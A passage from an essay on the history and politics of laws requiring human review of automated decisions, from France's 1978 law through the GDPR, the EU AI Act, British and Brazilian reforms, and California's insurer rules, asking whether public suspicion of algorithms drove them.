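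The algorithm was only one source of suspicion in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax administration's model gave each application a risk score, which could be higher if the applicant was not a Dutch citizen. An official then examined the applications with the highest scores, but was not told why the model had rated them as risky. Other families came under suspicion without any score. In 2014, for example, a fraud team stopped payments to about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency.

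Officials applied a harsh rule regardless of how a case began. A family could lose its entire benefit for the year over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, and some families had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019.

*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, blamed the tax administration and ministers, but also parliament, which had passed the law, and the administrative courts, which had upheld its harsh application. The government resigned the next month. The model contributed to the discrimination. A fairer one would have sent different families to the investigators, but those families would have faced the same all-or-nothing rule.

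### England's exam grades

In England the algorithm was a check on human judgment, much as in Porter's cases. After the government canceled the 2020 school exams because of the pandemic, teachers gave each student a predicted grade and ranked the students in each subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, expected many of these grades to be too generous, and the education secretary had asked it to keep results close to those of earlier years.

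For larger classes, Ofqual's model did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted how many students at the school would get each grade, mainly from the school's past results, and then assigned those grades in the order the teachers had ranked the students. An excellent student at a school that had rarely produced a top grade might not get one. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they had more classes of that size.

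When the A-level results came out on 13 August, about 39 percent of the grades (some 280,000) were lower than teachers had predicted. Students protested, and Green cites their chant of "Fuck the algorithm" as an example of public resistance to automated decisions. Four days after the results, the government let students use their teachers' predicted grades if those were higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson later told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

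The Office for Statistics Regulation concluded in its official 2021 review that any statistical model would have struggled to win public confidence in those circumstances, and that confidence depended on much more than the model's technical quality. The model largely did what the education secretary wanted, which was to prevent a jump in grades. It also gave some students lower grades because of their schools' past results, and no technical adjustment could have fixed that without better information about each student. The protests are weak evidence that people prefer human judgment, because the human judgment on offer came with higher grades.

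### Machine or institution?

People who followed these scandals could conclude that computers should not make such decisions, or that governments cannot be trusted to use them. The surveys contain evidence of both views.

Trust in AI varies widely with who is using it. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* gives Americans' net trust in different users of AI, meaning the share who trust them to use it responsibly minus the share who do not. Net trust was −28 points for the federal government and +16 for the respondents themselves. That gap is hard to explain if people object only to the technology, although they also naturally think well of themselves. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 55 percent trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them, and 58 percent trusted chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives.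 These figures do not show that people would want a chatbot to replace an official, because a chatbot that answers questions has no power over matters such as their rent.

The British public is also suspicious of the government, which writes the rules. According to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*, 84 percent of people in an Ada Lovelace Institute poll feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest.

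In the OECD survey, people who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI. Those who expected it to regulate new technology appropriately were confident of 0.75 more of the six outcomes than otherwise similar people who did not. That difference was larger than for any other aspect of government in the analysis. People who worried about money or expected discrimination tended to trust the government less and were also more skeptical of its AI. These are correlations, and some people may be more trusting of everything.

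Distrust of government does not easily explain other results from the same survey. Forty-one percent of people aged 50 and over were not confident of any of the six outcomes, compared with 24 percent of those under 30, even though older people trust their national governments slightly more. People in countries with high trust in government are not consistently more optimistic about its use of AI either. In Norway, where trust is high, more than 40 percent of people had no confidence in any of the outcomes. Many of the laboratory experiments also found aversion to algorithms where no government was involved.

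Distrust of the institution probably accounts for much of the suspicion of automated government, but people also object to the machines themselves, most strongly when the decision is a judgment on a person, as in criminal sentencing. People can also find it hard to separate the two kinds of distrust. Only 18 percent of the British participants had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, yet 59 percent were concerned about it, up from 44 percent two years earlier, although the two samples differed somewhat. Most of those concerned must have been relying on their views of AI or the benefits system, not on experience of the program. Paaßen and colleagues add that people can both trust and distrust the same system, so a claimant may trust a program to add up her income but distrust what the office will do with the total.

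A better test would ask people whether they would accept decisions made by different agencies using the same program, and by the same agency with and without it. Having an official take over might satisfy people who object only to the program, but those who distrust the agency would be helped more by a tribunal or auditor independent of it.

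## Where did the first rules come from?

The first human-in-the-loop rule, article 2 of a French law of January 1978, grew out of a scandal about government files. People were alarmed that the state planned to link the information its departments held about them. The scandal did not involve automated decisions. The ban on those came later, from jurists and politicians who were thinking about how judges and officials would behave once they had computers.

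### SAFARI

In the early 1970s INSEE, the French statistics institute, was computerizing its population register. It named the project SAFARI, an acronym for an automated system for administrative files and the register of individuals. The project was meant to identify each person by a single number in all public registers and files. In principle, an official could then link a person's tax, health insurance and police records.

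In March 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* ran a headline that played on the project's name, calling it a hunt for French people. Vitalis writes in *Informatique et liberté* that the secrecy around the file had done nothing to calm people's fears. The government renamed the project, and the prime minister forbade departments to link any more files without his permission. He also asked for a commission on computing and liberty that would work in the open, unlike earlier groups of experts.

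The government already knew about the problem. The Conseil d'État, its legal adviser and the highest administrative court, had made suggestions in 1971, and the justice ministry had studied the subject in 1972. Ministers had still not decided what to do when the scandal broke, so public alarm arguably forced them to act. A 2018 report of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, describes the law of 1978 as a reaction to files linked by the INSEE number. But opposition to linked files does not explain article 2, since a person can object to the state linking her files without having a view on who should decide her rent claim.

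### Great fear and little harm

The Commission informatique et libertés (1975) is usually known as the Tricot commission, after Bernard Tricot, its chief rapporteur. Most of its twelve members were senior judges, officials or law professors. They consulted unions, employers, lawyers and the computer industry, and had investigators study the files of tax offices, banks, the police and the social security system.

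At the start of their report, the members wrote that the new technology aroused more apprehension than hope among the public. They mentioned the strong reaction in the press and among the public to SAFARI and to the large "data banks" the administration was planning, but did not cite a survey there.

The Tricot commission looked for cases in which computers had damaged people's liberties and found few. For example, private agencies were offering to tell employers which workers to be wary of, but these agencies did not yet use automated files. People could rarely find out or dispute what a computer held about them, but the same was true of many paper files.

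The case for a law therefore rested on future risks. The number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974. Local health insurance funds had ten million people in their automated files and expected to have thirty million. The members admitted that people feared what computing might do more than what it was already doing, and they attributed this partly to its mystery and partly to the ambitions of its promoters. They still preferred to be a little too pessimistic, because most safeguards would take time to work.

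### The computer that makes no mistakes

Some of the commission's worries were about people trusting computers too much. Its members were disturbed by computers' reputation for never being wrong. A computer could detect a contradiction in its data, but it could not be surprised, so it would process a false record or a biased line of reasoning like any other. People would treat the result as authoritative anyway, and whoever had used the computer would usually have an interest in invoking that authority. This concern goes further than automation bias, since an official may rely on the program both because she believes it and because it ends an argument with a claimant.

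The members recommended something close to a human-in-the-loop rule. They wrote that computing would be useful if people used it to inform and prepare a decision and really exercised their own judgment before making it, but that leaving the assessment of human situations entirely to a machine would be an abdication. They made an exception for decisions that had to be automatic. Elsewhere they gave payroll as an example of processing that need not threaten liberty, because it applies precise rules to objective facts.

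The Tricot commission described the danger most fully in a passage about planning. Engineers were building computer models of urban transport, river basins and new towns, and these could show the consequences of a policy within minutes or hours. The official responsible for the decision generally could not analyze the model, and would have only common sense to counter an impressive display of apparently scientific resources. Power would tend to pass to the specialists who had built the model, and they would be abusing that power if they had secretly designed the model to favor one option.

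The commission evidently did not think that putting a human in charge was enough, since the official in this passage already has the final say and loses control anyway. It wanted officials to treat a model as one tool among others, and it wanted specialists to disclose their data and reasoning. If a decision affected people's liberties, those responsible would have to declare that they had used a model and answer questions from experts chosen by a new supervisory body. The main proposals at the end of the report include the supervisory body and a right for people to see and dispute their own data, but not a ban on automated decisions.

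### Article 2

Article 2 of the government's bill of 9 August 1976 prohibited completely automated decisions by courts and public administrations (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*). This was unusual, since neither the early data protection law of the German state of Hesse nor the German federal law dealt with the question.

Parliament made the article wider and stricter. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977), dated 17 November, it has one paragraph for courts and another for administrative and private decisions. The final version, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), dates from 21 December. It bars courts from basing any decision that involves an assessment of human behavior on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality.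 Administrative and private decisions that involve such an assessment can use this processing, but not as their only basis.

Because of the word "only", a public office or a bank could consult a computer's profile of someone as long as the decision also rested on something else. A judge could not use the profile at all, so the law kept even advisory systems of this kind out of the courts.

The extension to private decisions covered banks, insurers and employers. The Tricot commission had already imagined a business owner who failed to get a loan because of a program he knew nothing about, which used data he could not check.

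Even so, article 2 was narrow. A program that refuses a rent claim because the claimant's income is above the limit does not assess her behavior or profile her. Article 2 would probably not have protected the woman whose back pay counted against her, although it would have if the program had scored her as a likely fraudster. Article 3 would have been more useful to her, because it gave everyone a right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results that others used against them.

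Jacques Thyraud, who examined the bill for the Senate's law committee, set out the reasons for the ban in a 1977 report. According to Djeffal, the French legislators were reacting partly to "crime coefficients" in the United States. They may have heard of something like the US federal parole board's new points scale, which estimated prisoners' risk of reoffending. The legislators feared that decisions would lose their humane character, though they accepted that human decisions could also be wrong. They also feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially in decisions that required interpreting the law.

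Thyraud's report contains two fears. The worry about humane decisions resembles the objection, common in later experiments, that a machine reduces people to numbers. The worry about responsibility concerns officials. Besides sharing the public's fear of what machines would do to people, the drafters feared that officials would be too willing to let machines decide.

A human decision-maker may satisfy people who fear computers, but she adds little protection if she tends to defer to the computer's output. In that case, it is safer not to show her the output at all. Parliament took this approach for judges, but for officials and companies it required only that the decision also have some other basis. Article 2 did nothing to stop the person who supplied that basis from deferring to the computer.

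### The opposition's bill

On 25 October 1977, while the government's bill was still before parliament, Communist senators introduced their own, *Proposition de loi sur les libertés, les fichiers et l'informatique* (Lederman, Rosette and Ooghe, 1977). They wrote that the public's "legitimate apprehensions" had led the government to act. But they thought the government's bill was meant less to protect liberties than to institutionalize automated processing, in order to satisfy large companies and strengthen an authoritarian regime. Decades later, Green made a similar complaint about human oversight policies.

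The Communists thought computers could reduce bureaucracy and serve democracy, but they objected to who would control them. In their view, the supervisory commission in the government's bill would not be independent, and the exceptions for state security and the public interest were too broad. Under their own bill, parliament would have chosen half of the commission's twenty members, and works councils could have refused the processing of employees' data.

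The accusation had some merit. Under the final law, a company could start processing personal data as soon as it had a receipt for its declaration, and the supervisory commission had to issue that receipt without delay. However, the Communist bill also required only a declaration from most companies, unless the works council objected.

The two sides hardly differed on automated decisions. Article 4 of the Communist bill barred courts and administrative bodies from basing a decision that assessed human behavior solely on automated processing. Like the government's original bill, it did not cover private decisions, and it would have let judges consider a computer's output. It was broader than the final article 2 in one respect, because it did not mention profiles or personalities.

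Lederman and colleagues opposed the government but still believed that public fear had motivated it, which makes their account useful evidence of its motives. They also had their own reason to invoke the public. They mostly warned of linked files, misuse of personal information and a police state. Their closest argument for article 4 was that relying on computing alone could give a stereotyped image of a person, contrary to what he really was. They did not mention any public demand for human decision-makers.

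### From France to the European Union

At first very few countries followed the French example, and the Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, did not cover automated decisions. The rule spread because the European Union included it in the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which every member state had to put into its own law.

The European Commission's first draft, in 1990, copied the French rule for administrative and private decisions almost word for word. It turned the prohibition into a right "not to be subject" to such decisions and left out the courts. Like the French rule, it had no exceptions.

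In its 1992 opinion, the European Parliament accepted that some automated decisions might be necessary and added exceptions. It also wanted people to have a right to learn and challenge the information and arguments behind an automated result that went against them, which is very close to article 3 of the French law. The Commission's revised draft of October 1992 stated the right first and then the exceptions, and later versions kept this order. Djeffal mentions reports that member governments disagreed about whether to have such a rule.

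| Text | Decisions covered | When a computer may decide alone | Safeguards for the person in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| **French law, 1978** (article 2) | Court, administrative and private decisions that assess behavior by means of a profile | Never, and courts may not use the profile at all | None needed |
| **Commission draft, 1990** (article 14) | Administrative and private decisions that assess conduct by means of a profile | Never | None needed |
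| **Directive, 1995** (article 15) | Decisions with legal or significant effects that evaluate personal aspects, such as creditworthiness or performance at work | For a contract, or if a law authorizes it | A chance to put her point of view, or other suitable measures, unless the contract decision grants her request |
| **GDPR, 2016** (article 22) | Any decision with legal or similarly significant effects | If a contract makes it necessary, a law authorizes it or the person explicitly consents | For contracts and consent, at least human intervention and a chance to put her view and contest the decision; otherwise whatever safeguards the law provides |

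The exceptions changed the human's place in the process, which is why some officials take up a case only when the claimant complains. The French rule required something besides the computer's profile before anyone made the decision. Under the directive, a bank could let a program refuse a loan if the applicant had a chance to give their point of view. Neither text mentions a human. "Human intervention" appears in the Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR as one example of a safeguard, and the final regulation makes it a right when a decision rests on a contract or consent.

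In 2014 the European Parliament tried to make the rule stricter. Its version would have prohibited significant decisions that relied "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and required a human assessment with an explanation. The word "predominantly" might have covered decisions in which an official simply approves whatever the system recommends. Negotiators dropped the word, which left courts and regulators to work out how much a human must do before a decision is no longer solely automated.

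The GDPR is looser about consent than the earlier texts. The Commission had ruled out consent as an exception when it drafted the directive. But the GDPR covers more decisions, because the rule no longer requires that a program evaluate someone's personality or conduct. Article 22 can therefore apply to a refusal to rent based on simple arithmetic. The Council of Europe has since added a similar right to its convention for cases where nobody has considered the person's views.

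### Data shadows and deferential officials

The European Commission gave two main reasons for the rule in the explanations that accompanied its drafts of 1990 and 1992. One was that powerful institutions could build extensive profiles of people. If an institution based a decision solely on such a profile, or "data shadow", the person could no longer influence the decision.

The Commission's argument was more about participation than accuracy. A program that uses only tax records gives the woman claiming rent no way to explain her back pay, and even if her record were complete, she would have no part in the decision. Unlike the research on procedural justice, the Commission's argument was about power, and it would have applied even to people who felt well treated.

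The Commission's other reason, given in 1992, was that a human decision-maker might attach too much weight to software's results, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". It said that software was becoming more sophisticated and that its results had "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character". The Tricot commission had used much the same language about abdication, and Thyraud had written of a flight from responsibility.

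The concern that officials give too much weight to a computer's result is a strange argument for this rule, because a decision made that way does not rest solely on automated processing, at least on a plain reading. The directive would protect the claimant only if a decision by an official who defers to the computer counted as solely automated, and its text did not settle that. Concern about data shadows fits the rule better, because an official who listens to the claimant gives her back some influence, though one who only reads her data shadow on a screen does not.

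Djeffal points out that the Commission described the misuse of automated decisions as a future danger, which implies that it was not yet a serious problem. The Tricot commission, in 1975, was also acting before much harm had occurred. The drafters in both cases can hardly have been responding to widespread public experience of automated decisions, but they could have been responding to what people imagined.

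### Why the United States did not follow

Americans protested against government data banks before the French did. In the mid-1960s, a plan for a national data bank met such a strong reaction at hearings in the House of Representatives that it was never carried out, according to the Gouvernement du Canada's *L'ordinateur et la vie privée* (1972). Congress later passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and the Privacy Act of 1974, which gave people rights to find out what certain files held about them and to dispute mistakes. But Congress did not pass a general rule against automated decisions, so fear of government files cannot fully explain article 2.

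Meg Leta Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, attributes the difference between European and American law to the political ideas about automation and personhood behind each. European lawmakers came to see full automation as a threat to the dignity of the person concerned, and a human in the loop as the way to protect it. American law, in Jones's account, treated computers as fair and objective, and so encouraged full automation. On this view, removing the human can protect people because it removes the human's prejudices.

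American credit law fits this account well. In 1976 Congress extended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending, to cover age. It allowed lenders to count an applicant's age in a statistical scoring system if the system was "demonstrably and statistically sound" and did not lower elderly applicants' scores because of their age. Loan officers who relied on their own judgment had less freedom to consider age. Less than two years later, French law prohibited banks from relying on an automated profile alone. Congress was guarding against prejudiced loan officers, while French legislators were guarding against the machine and officials who defer to it.

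Jones's contrast works less well for public benefits. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an American agency that finds a discrepancy by comparing databases generally may not cut a person's federal benefits until it has independently verified the information. It must also give the person notice and time to contest the finding. A rule like this would have done more for the woman with the back pay than article 2 of the French law. It rests only on the knowledge that database matches can be misleading, not on any theory of dignity.

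## Did public suspicion lead legislators to require a human?

In France in the 1970s, the public feared linked files, while jurists and politicians worried about automated decisions. Legislators who have written human-in-the-loop rules since 2018 have faced far more public suspicion of algorithms, as shown by large surveys and scandals such as the one over England's exam grades. But a law that follows public suspicion may have other causes, so the timing alone does not show that legislators required a human because voters distrusted machines.

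### What would count as evidence?

Legislators' stated reasons are the easiest evidence to find. European laws open with recitals, numbered paragraphs that set out their purpose, and governments publish consultations and explain their vetoes. These reasons call for some caution, because a government can cite building public trust, which hardly anyone objects to, in support of almost any rule. They are stronger evidence if they explain why legislators chose a human reviewer over, say, an independent audit.

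A legislature that acts soon after a scandal may be responding to it, but a scandal also helps people who already wanted the rule for their own reasons. And the public may have been angry about something other than automation.

The most informative evidence is probably the outcome of government attempts to remove a human-in-the-loop rule. If public suspicion keeps the rule in place, these attempts should meet public resistance and usually fail. Britain and Brazil have both tried to remove such a rule, with different results.

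### Trust as a condition for using AI

The European Union has been the most explicit about trust. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out the thinking behind the AI Act fourteen months before the Commission proposed the law. The Commission wrote that citizens feared being "left powerless" in the face of algorithmic decision-making, and that lack of trust was "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". It gave no source for the second claim. It argued that clear rules would build trust among consumers and businesses, who would then adopt AI faster.

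Distrust is an economic problem in this argument. The Commission had a "twin objective" of promoting AI and addressing its risks, and it worried that suspicious people might refuse to use AI. That worry could have led it to require a human reviewer even if the public had never asked for one.

The Commission instead justified human oversight as a way to help ensure that an AI system did not "undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects". In one of its examples, only a human could reject an application for social security benefits. In another, a program could refuse someone a credit card as long as a human could review the refusal afterward.

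The Commission took the human oversight requirement from its High-Level Expert Group, which in April 2019 had included human agency and oversight among seven requirements for trustworthy AI. More than 350 organizations then tested the group's checklist. From their feedback, the Commission concluded that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover human oversight. Both the experts' proposal and the Commission's finding came before it consulted the public on a law.

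The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) reports 1,215 responses. Forty-two percent of those who answered the question saw a need for new legislation, and only 3 percent thought existing law was fully sufficient. Fifty-six percent of citizens favored legislation, compared with 11 percent of large companies. Between 83 and 91 percent of respondents rated each of the six proposed requirements, including human oversight, important or very important.

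These respondents had chosen to take part, and they approved of all six requirements almost equally, so the results don't show a special demand for a human. Citizens had firmer views on systems that identify people in public places, for example by their faces, and 55 percent wanted a ban. People who are suspicious enough of a technology may want it banned rather than supervised.

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) kept both of the Commission's aims. Recital 1 gives its purpose as "to promote the uptake of human centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and recital 6 refers to "the need to build trust". Recital 3 adds a motive unrelated to suspicion, to stop different national rules from dividing the European market.

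Scholars disagree about how much the Act is concerned with people's trust. *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act sets no explicit policy goal on human trust. Laux, writing about the 2021 proposal, counts creating trust as one of three rationales for human oversight, along with better and safer performance and values such as dignity and accountability. But the Act's article on oversight mentions only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Trust was a reason for the whole law, so it cannot explain why the law requires a human in addition to good data and accurate records.

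### Trustworthy, or just acceptable?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) doubt that the AI Act will produce the trust the European Commission wanted. They argue that the Commission's 2021 proposal conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks.

The proposal banned uses of AI whose risks were "unacceptable". It allowed high-risk systems onto the market if they met certain requirements and their remaining risks were "acceptable", and a system that passed was supposed to be trustworthy. In many cases the system's developer could make this assessment itself. The people the system would make decisions about had no defined role. The developer of the benefits program, for example, could judge its rate of wrongful refusals acceptable and sell it to the office without asking claimants, who might think the rate far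 too high.

Laux and colleagues also question whether rules about risk lead to trust. Studies find that people who trust institutions tend to accept technological risks, but it is unclear which causes which. If trust in regulators makes people accept a technology, the Act will work only if people trust it. If people trust regulators because they already like the technology, the results of AI will matter more than any legal assurance. Laux and colleagues object to declaring a system trustworthy before anyone has used it. They think trustworthiness depends on continuing controls, communication and accountability, in the institution as well as in the technology.

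*How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* gives a more favorable reading, in which certification lets people rely on a system without examining it themselves. High-risk systems carry the same CE conformity mark as toys and electrical goods, and regulators oversee the process behind it. This could work for people who know and trust the mark, though a benefits claimant may never see it.

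The argument about uptake fits public services poorly. A shopper who distrusts an AI product can decline to buy it, but, as Laux and colleagues point out, citizens often have no choice about whether a public service uses AI. A benefits office decides whether to adopt a program, and a claimant's distrust affects that decision only if she can put pressure on the office, for example by protesting or appealing.

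### Britain tries to remove the right

Britain kept Article 22 of the GDPR when it left the European Union. In 2021 a government taskforce on regulatory reform recommended abolishing it, and in September the government put the idea to consultation. According to the civil liberties group Statewatch, the government asked whether Article 22 "should be removed and solely automated decision making permitted" wherever an organization had a lawful ground for using the data and followed other data protection law. The Law Gazette reported that the aim was to encourage a "data driven economy".

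The proposal to end the right to human review came only a year after England's exam grades scandal. This timing suggests that public anger about algorithms does not control what governments propose.

The consultation received 2,924 responses, according to the law firm Wiggin's summary, *Government publishes response to its consultation on reforms to UK’s data protection*. The government dropped the proposal in June 2022. The Law Gazette reported that the government acknowledged that the "vast majority of respondents" had opposed it and saw human review as a key safeguard. Some had also warned of damage to Britain's reputation "as a trustworthy jurisdiction" for automated decisions, according to the government's response, quoted in the Law Gazette.

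This opposition does not measure public opinion, although it looks like suspicion. Wiggin describes the respondents as organizations, and those with strong views had the most reason to write. Statewatch strongly disagreed with removal. *ORG response to Data*, from the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, attacked the wider reforms as a "cynical corporate rulebook" and listed fields, from credit scoring to housing, where data-driven technologies could harm people or discriminate against them. Such groups may speak for many others. The warning about reputation also concerned foreign governments and businesses. The European Union lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection it considers adequate, so Britain had a commercial reason to stay close to the GDPR.

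The UK government planned to change Article 22 from a general restriction into a right to certain safeguards. According to *Plans to reform the UK’s data protection regime represent an important evolution*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the article would remain "in some form".

Parliament made that change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, after an election brought in a new government. Most organizations can now make a significant decision by computer alone without needing a contract, explicit consent or a specific law to authorize it, although stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, "obtain human intervention" and contest it, so the law still requires a human, but mainly as someone people can appeal to.

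The British Parliament relaxed the rule even though surveys had found growing public concern about AI that assesses benefit claims. Organized opposition saved the right to human review, but wider public suspicion did not strengthen it.

### Brazil removes the human

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 gave people the right to have a human (a "natural person") review decisions that a computer had made alone and that affected their interests. Congress passed the law a few months after the GDPR took effect and the scandal broke over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data about tens of millions of Facebook users. As with SAFARI in France, people were alarmed about the use of personal information. The rule on automated decisions was one part of a larger law, and legislators had a European model for it.

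In December 2018, President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that takes effect immediately but needs the approval of Congress to last. It deleted the reference to a natural person, so people could still request a review, but another program could carry it out. Congress restored the requirement for a human in 2019 and left the data protection authority to adapt it to an organization's size and the amount of data it processed. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the new clause that July.

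Bolsonaro's official reasons for the veto were economic. He argued that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business models unworkable, particularly those of start-ups. It would also, he said, make credit risk harder to assess and reduce the supply of credit, which would affect inflation. He exaggerated the burden, since the clause would have let the authority adjust the requirement, but Congress let the veto stand.

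Brazilians may have been as suspicious of algorithms as the British were, but few could have noticed losing the right to human review. Brazil removed it before the data protection law took effect in 2020, so nobody had used it. Banks and start-ups, however, knew what human review might cost them. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 has reopened the argument by including a right to human review for high-risk systems.

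### A doctor must refuse the treatment

American health insurers can refuse to pay for treatment that they consider medically unnecessary. In September 2024 California's governor signed the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which prohibits insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on these grounds. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws with similar aims in 2025.

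Here the timing fits well with the idea that public suspicion led legislators to act. In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large insurer, had used a program to help them refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That November, relatives of elderly patients sued another insurer, UnitedHealth, alleging that it had used a faulty algorithm to cut off the patients' care.

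But Cigna's doctors were already signing the refusals, and the complaint was that they did so without opening the patients' files. A law requiring only a doctor's signature would have changed nothing. Arizona's legislators seem to have understood this, since they required an insurer's medical director to review each denial individually and use independent medical judgment.

California had also required a qualified clinician for such refusals since 2000, well before the current concern about AI. That rule followed a public backlash against insurers that had cut costs by overruling patients' doctors. The legislature extended the rule to AI in 2024, so distrust of insurers may explain the newer law better than distrust of machines.

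The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the 2024 bill. Its members spend a lot of time justifying treatments to insurers and may lose income when insurers refuse to pay. They would have had good reason to want the law even if the public had been indifferent.

### The American proposals of 2026

By 2026 human review had also become a standard proposal for American government agencies. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, calls it the default answer to concerns about public-sector AI and points to the White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and new state legislation. Critics have called the framework too aspirational and weak on accountability. The states have done more to turn the idea into administrative rules. Spatola cites a brief on Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana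 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group. The brief describes human review obligations alongside inventories of AI systems, impact assessments and central supervision.

Spatola describes the logic of requiring a human as "politically reassuring". An AI system assists, a person reviews its output, and accountability seems to remain intact. Reassurance implies that somebody is worried. That could be the public, but it could also be an agency that fears lawsuits or a governor who remembers another state's scandal. Maryland and Texas have very different politics, so the idea probably doesn't depend on one party's voters.

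### The MABA-MABA trap

Legislators can also require a human reviewer without thinking about public opinion. Crootof and colleagues describe a reasoning mistake they call the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Paul Fitts drew up the original list in 1951 for air traffic control, and it rated machines better at routine and repetitive tasks and humans better at improvising.

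A legislator who falls into the trap starts by noticing an algorithm's weaknesses. It handles unusual cases badly, for example, and may be unable to give reasons that a person would accept. Humans can do these things, so the legislator adds one to the process and expects the combination to have the strengths of both. In the benefits office, the program is fast and the official can understand a letter about back pay, so together they should be able to process claims quickly and take account of letters.

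Crootof and colleagues object that combining a human with a program creates a new system with its own problems. An official who has to keep pace with the program has no time to read the letters, and if she reads them all, the office loses the speed it bought the program for. Engineers have studied such problems for decades, but Crootof and colleagues find almost no sign of this research in the law.

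One example is the 2017 collision of the American destroyer USS John McCain with another ship, which killed ten sailors. The navigation system had been prone to errors, so the captain used it in manual mode, which gave the crew more control but helped cause the accident. He did not know that manual mode removed several safeguards and allowed helmsmen to transfer the steering from one station to another without realizing it. The display showed which station was in control, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed the mistake.

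State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the California law, argued that an algorithm cannot fully know a patient's history and needs, and the law accordingly puts a clinician in charge of decisions to refuse care. His argument does not depend on public opinion, but it closely resembles the objection of patients in experiments who feared that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. Legislators may share the public's intuitions about machines, in which case both would favor a human even if neither had influenced the other.

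### Other explanations

The traditional European explanation for requiring a human is dignity. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which a machine's decision about a person is disrespectful in itself, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because of what she does, such as listening to objections. Open Rights Group invoked human dignity in its British response, and the Commission listed it among the values that AI could threaten. But the AI Act also requires human oversight of systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water supplies, and these make no decisions about people. The strong version does not fit the California law either, because insurers there can still let a program approve treatment, and an approval is a decision about the patient just as a refusal is.

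Fear of error explains why California treats approvals and refusals differently. Someone wrongly refused treatment may suffer serious harm, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money. Michigan provides another example. Its unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, and a later audit found that 93 percent of the accusations MIDAS made without human review were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every finding of fraud. Yet Crootof and colleagues report that 44 percent of accusations had been wrong even with a human reviewer, so accuracy alone would have been a reason to do much more than add a reviewer. Fear of error is also hard to separate from public suspicion, since many people distrust algorithms because they expect mistakes.

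Legislators may require a human so that there is someone to blame, though they are unlikely to admit it. Crootof and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the people who chose it. After the McCain collision, the Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. In California, a licensing board can discipline a clinician who signs an improper refusal. This could be a real safeguard or a way to shift responsibility from the insurer. The British and Brazilian documents offer little support for this explanation, and in both countries the organization remains legally responsible for how it uses people's data.

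Professional interests are clearest in health insurance. The American Medical Association prefers to call AI "augmented intelligence", which emphasizes assisting doctors over replacing them. Crootof and colleagues call the human's role a "warm body" when its purpose is to preserve a job. The insurance laws do preserve jobs for insurers' own medical reviewers, but California's doctors probably cared more about getting treatments approved. No comparable profession stood to gain from the British or Brazilian rules. In Brazil, organized economic interests were a reason to remove the requirement for a human.

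Copying explains much of the wording of these laws. Britain inherited its rule, Brazil had the GDPR as a model, and California built on its own statute. A legislature that copies a whole law may adopt the requirement for a human reviewer without debating it. Copying explains how a rule spreads better than whether it lasts, since Brazil dropped the requirement within months and Britain reconsidered its rule as soon as it was free to.

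Most of the cases look like compromises. Banning automated decisions would give up their savings, and allowing them without conditions would provoke opponents. Requiring a human reviewer lets automation go ahead while giving opponents a concession. The Commission wanted both to promote AI and to limit its risks. Britain allowed more automated decisions but kept human review for people who object, and California lets insurers use AI as long as a clinician makes the refusals. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop have a "stand-in" role, serving mainly as proof that somebody has done something about automation. Brazil is the exception, because its presidents were able to let companies go ahead without this concession.

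### How much does suspicion explain?

Public suspicion probably helps explain why legislators act at all, since they would have less reason to compromise if nobody objected to automated decisions. It explains less well why they chose to require a human, because suspicious people also ask for bans, explanations and stronger regulation. Experts, existing statutes and MABA-MABA thinking had more influence on that choice.

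The AI Act provides the best evidence of a causal link, because its drafters gave distrust as a reason for legislating. Even so, the Commission was responding to its own belief about how distrust affected the use of AI. In Britain, campaigners and other organizations demonstrably influenced the government, but it is uncertain how far they were expressing the wider public's suspicions.

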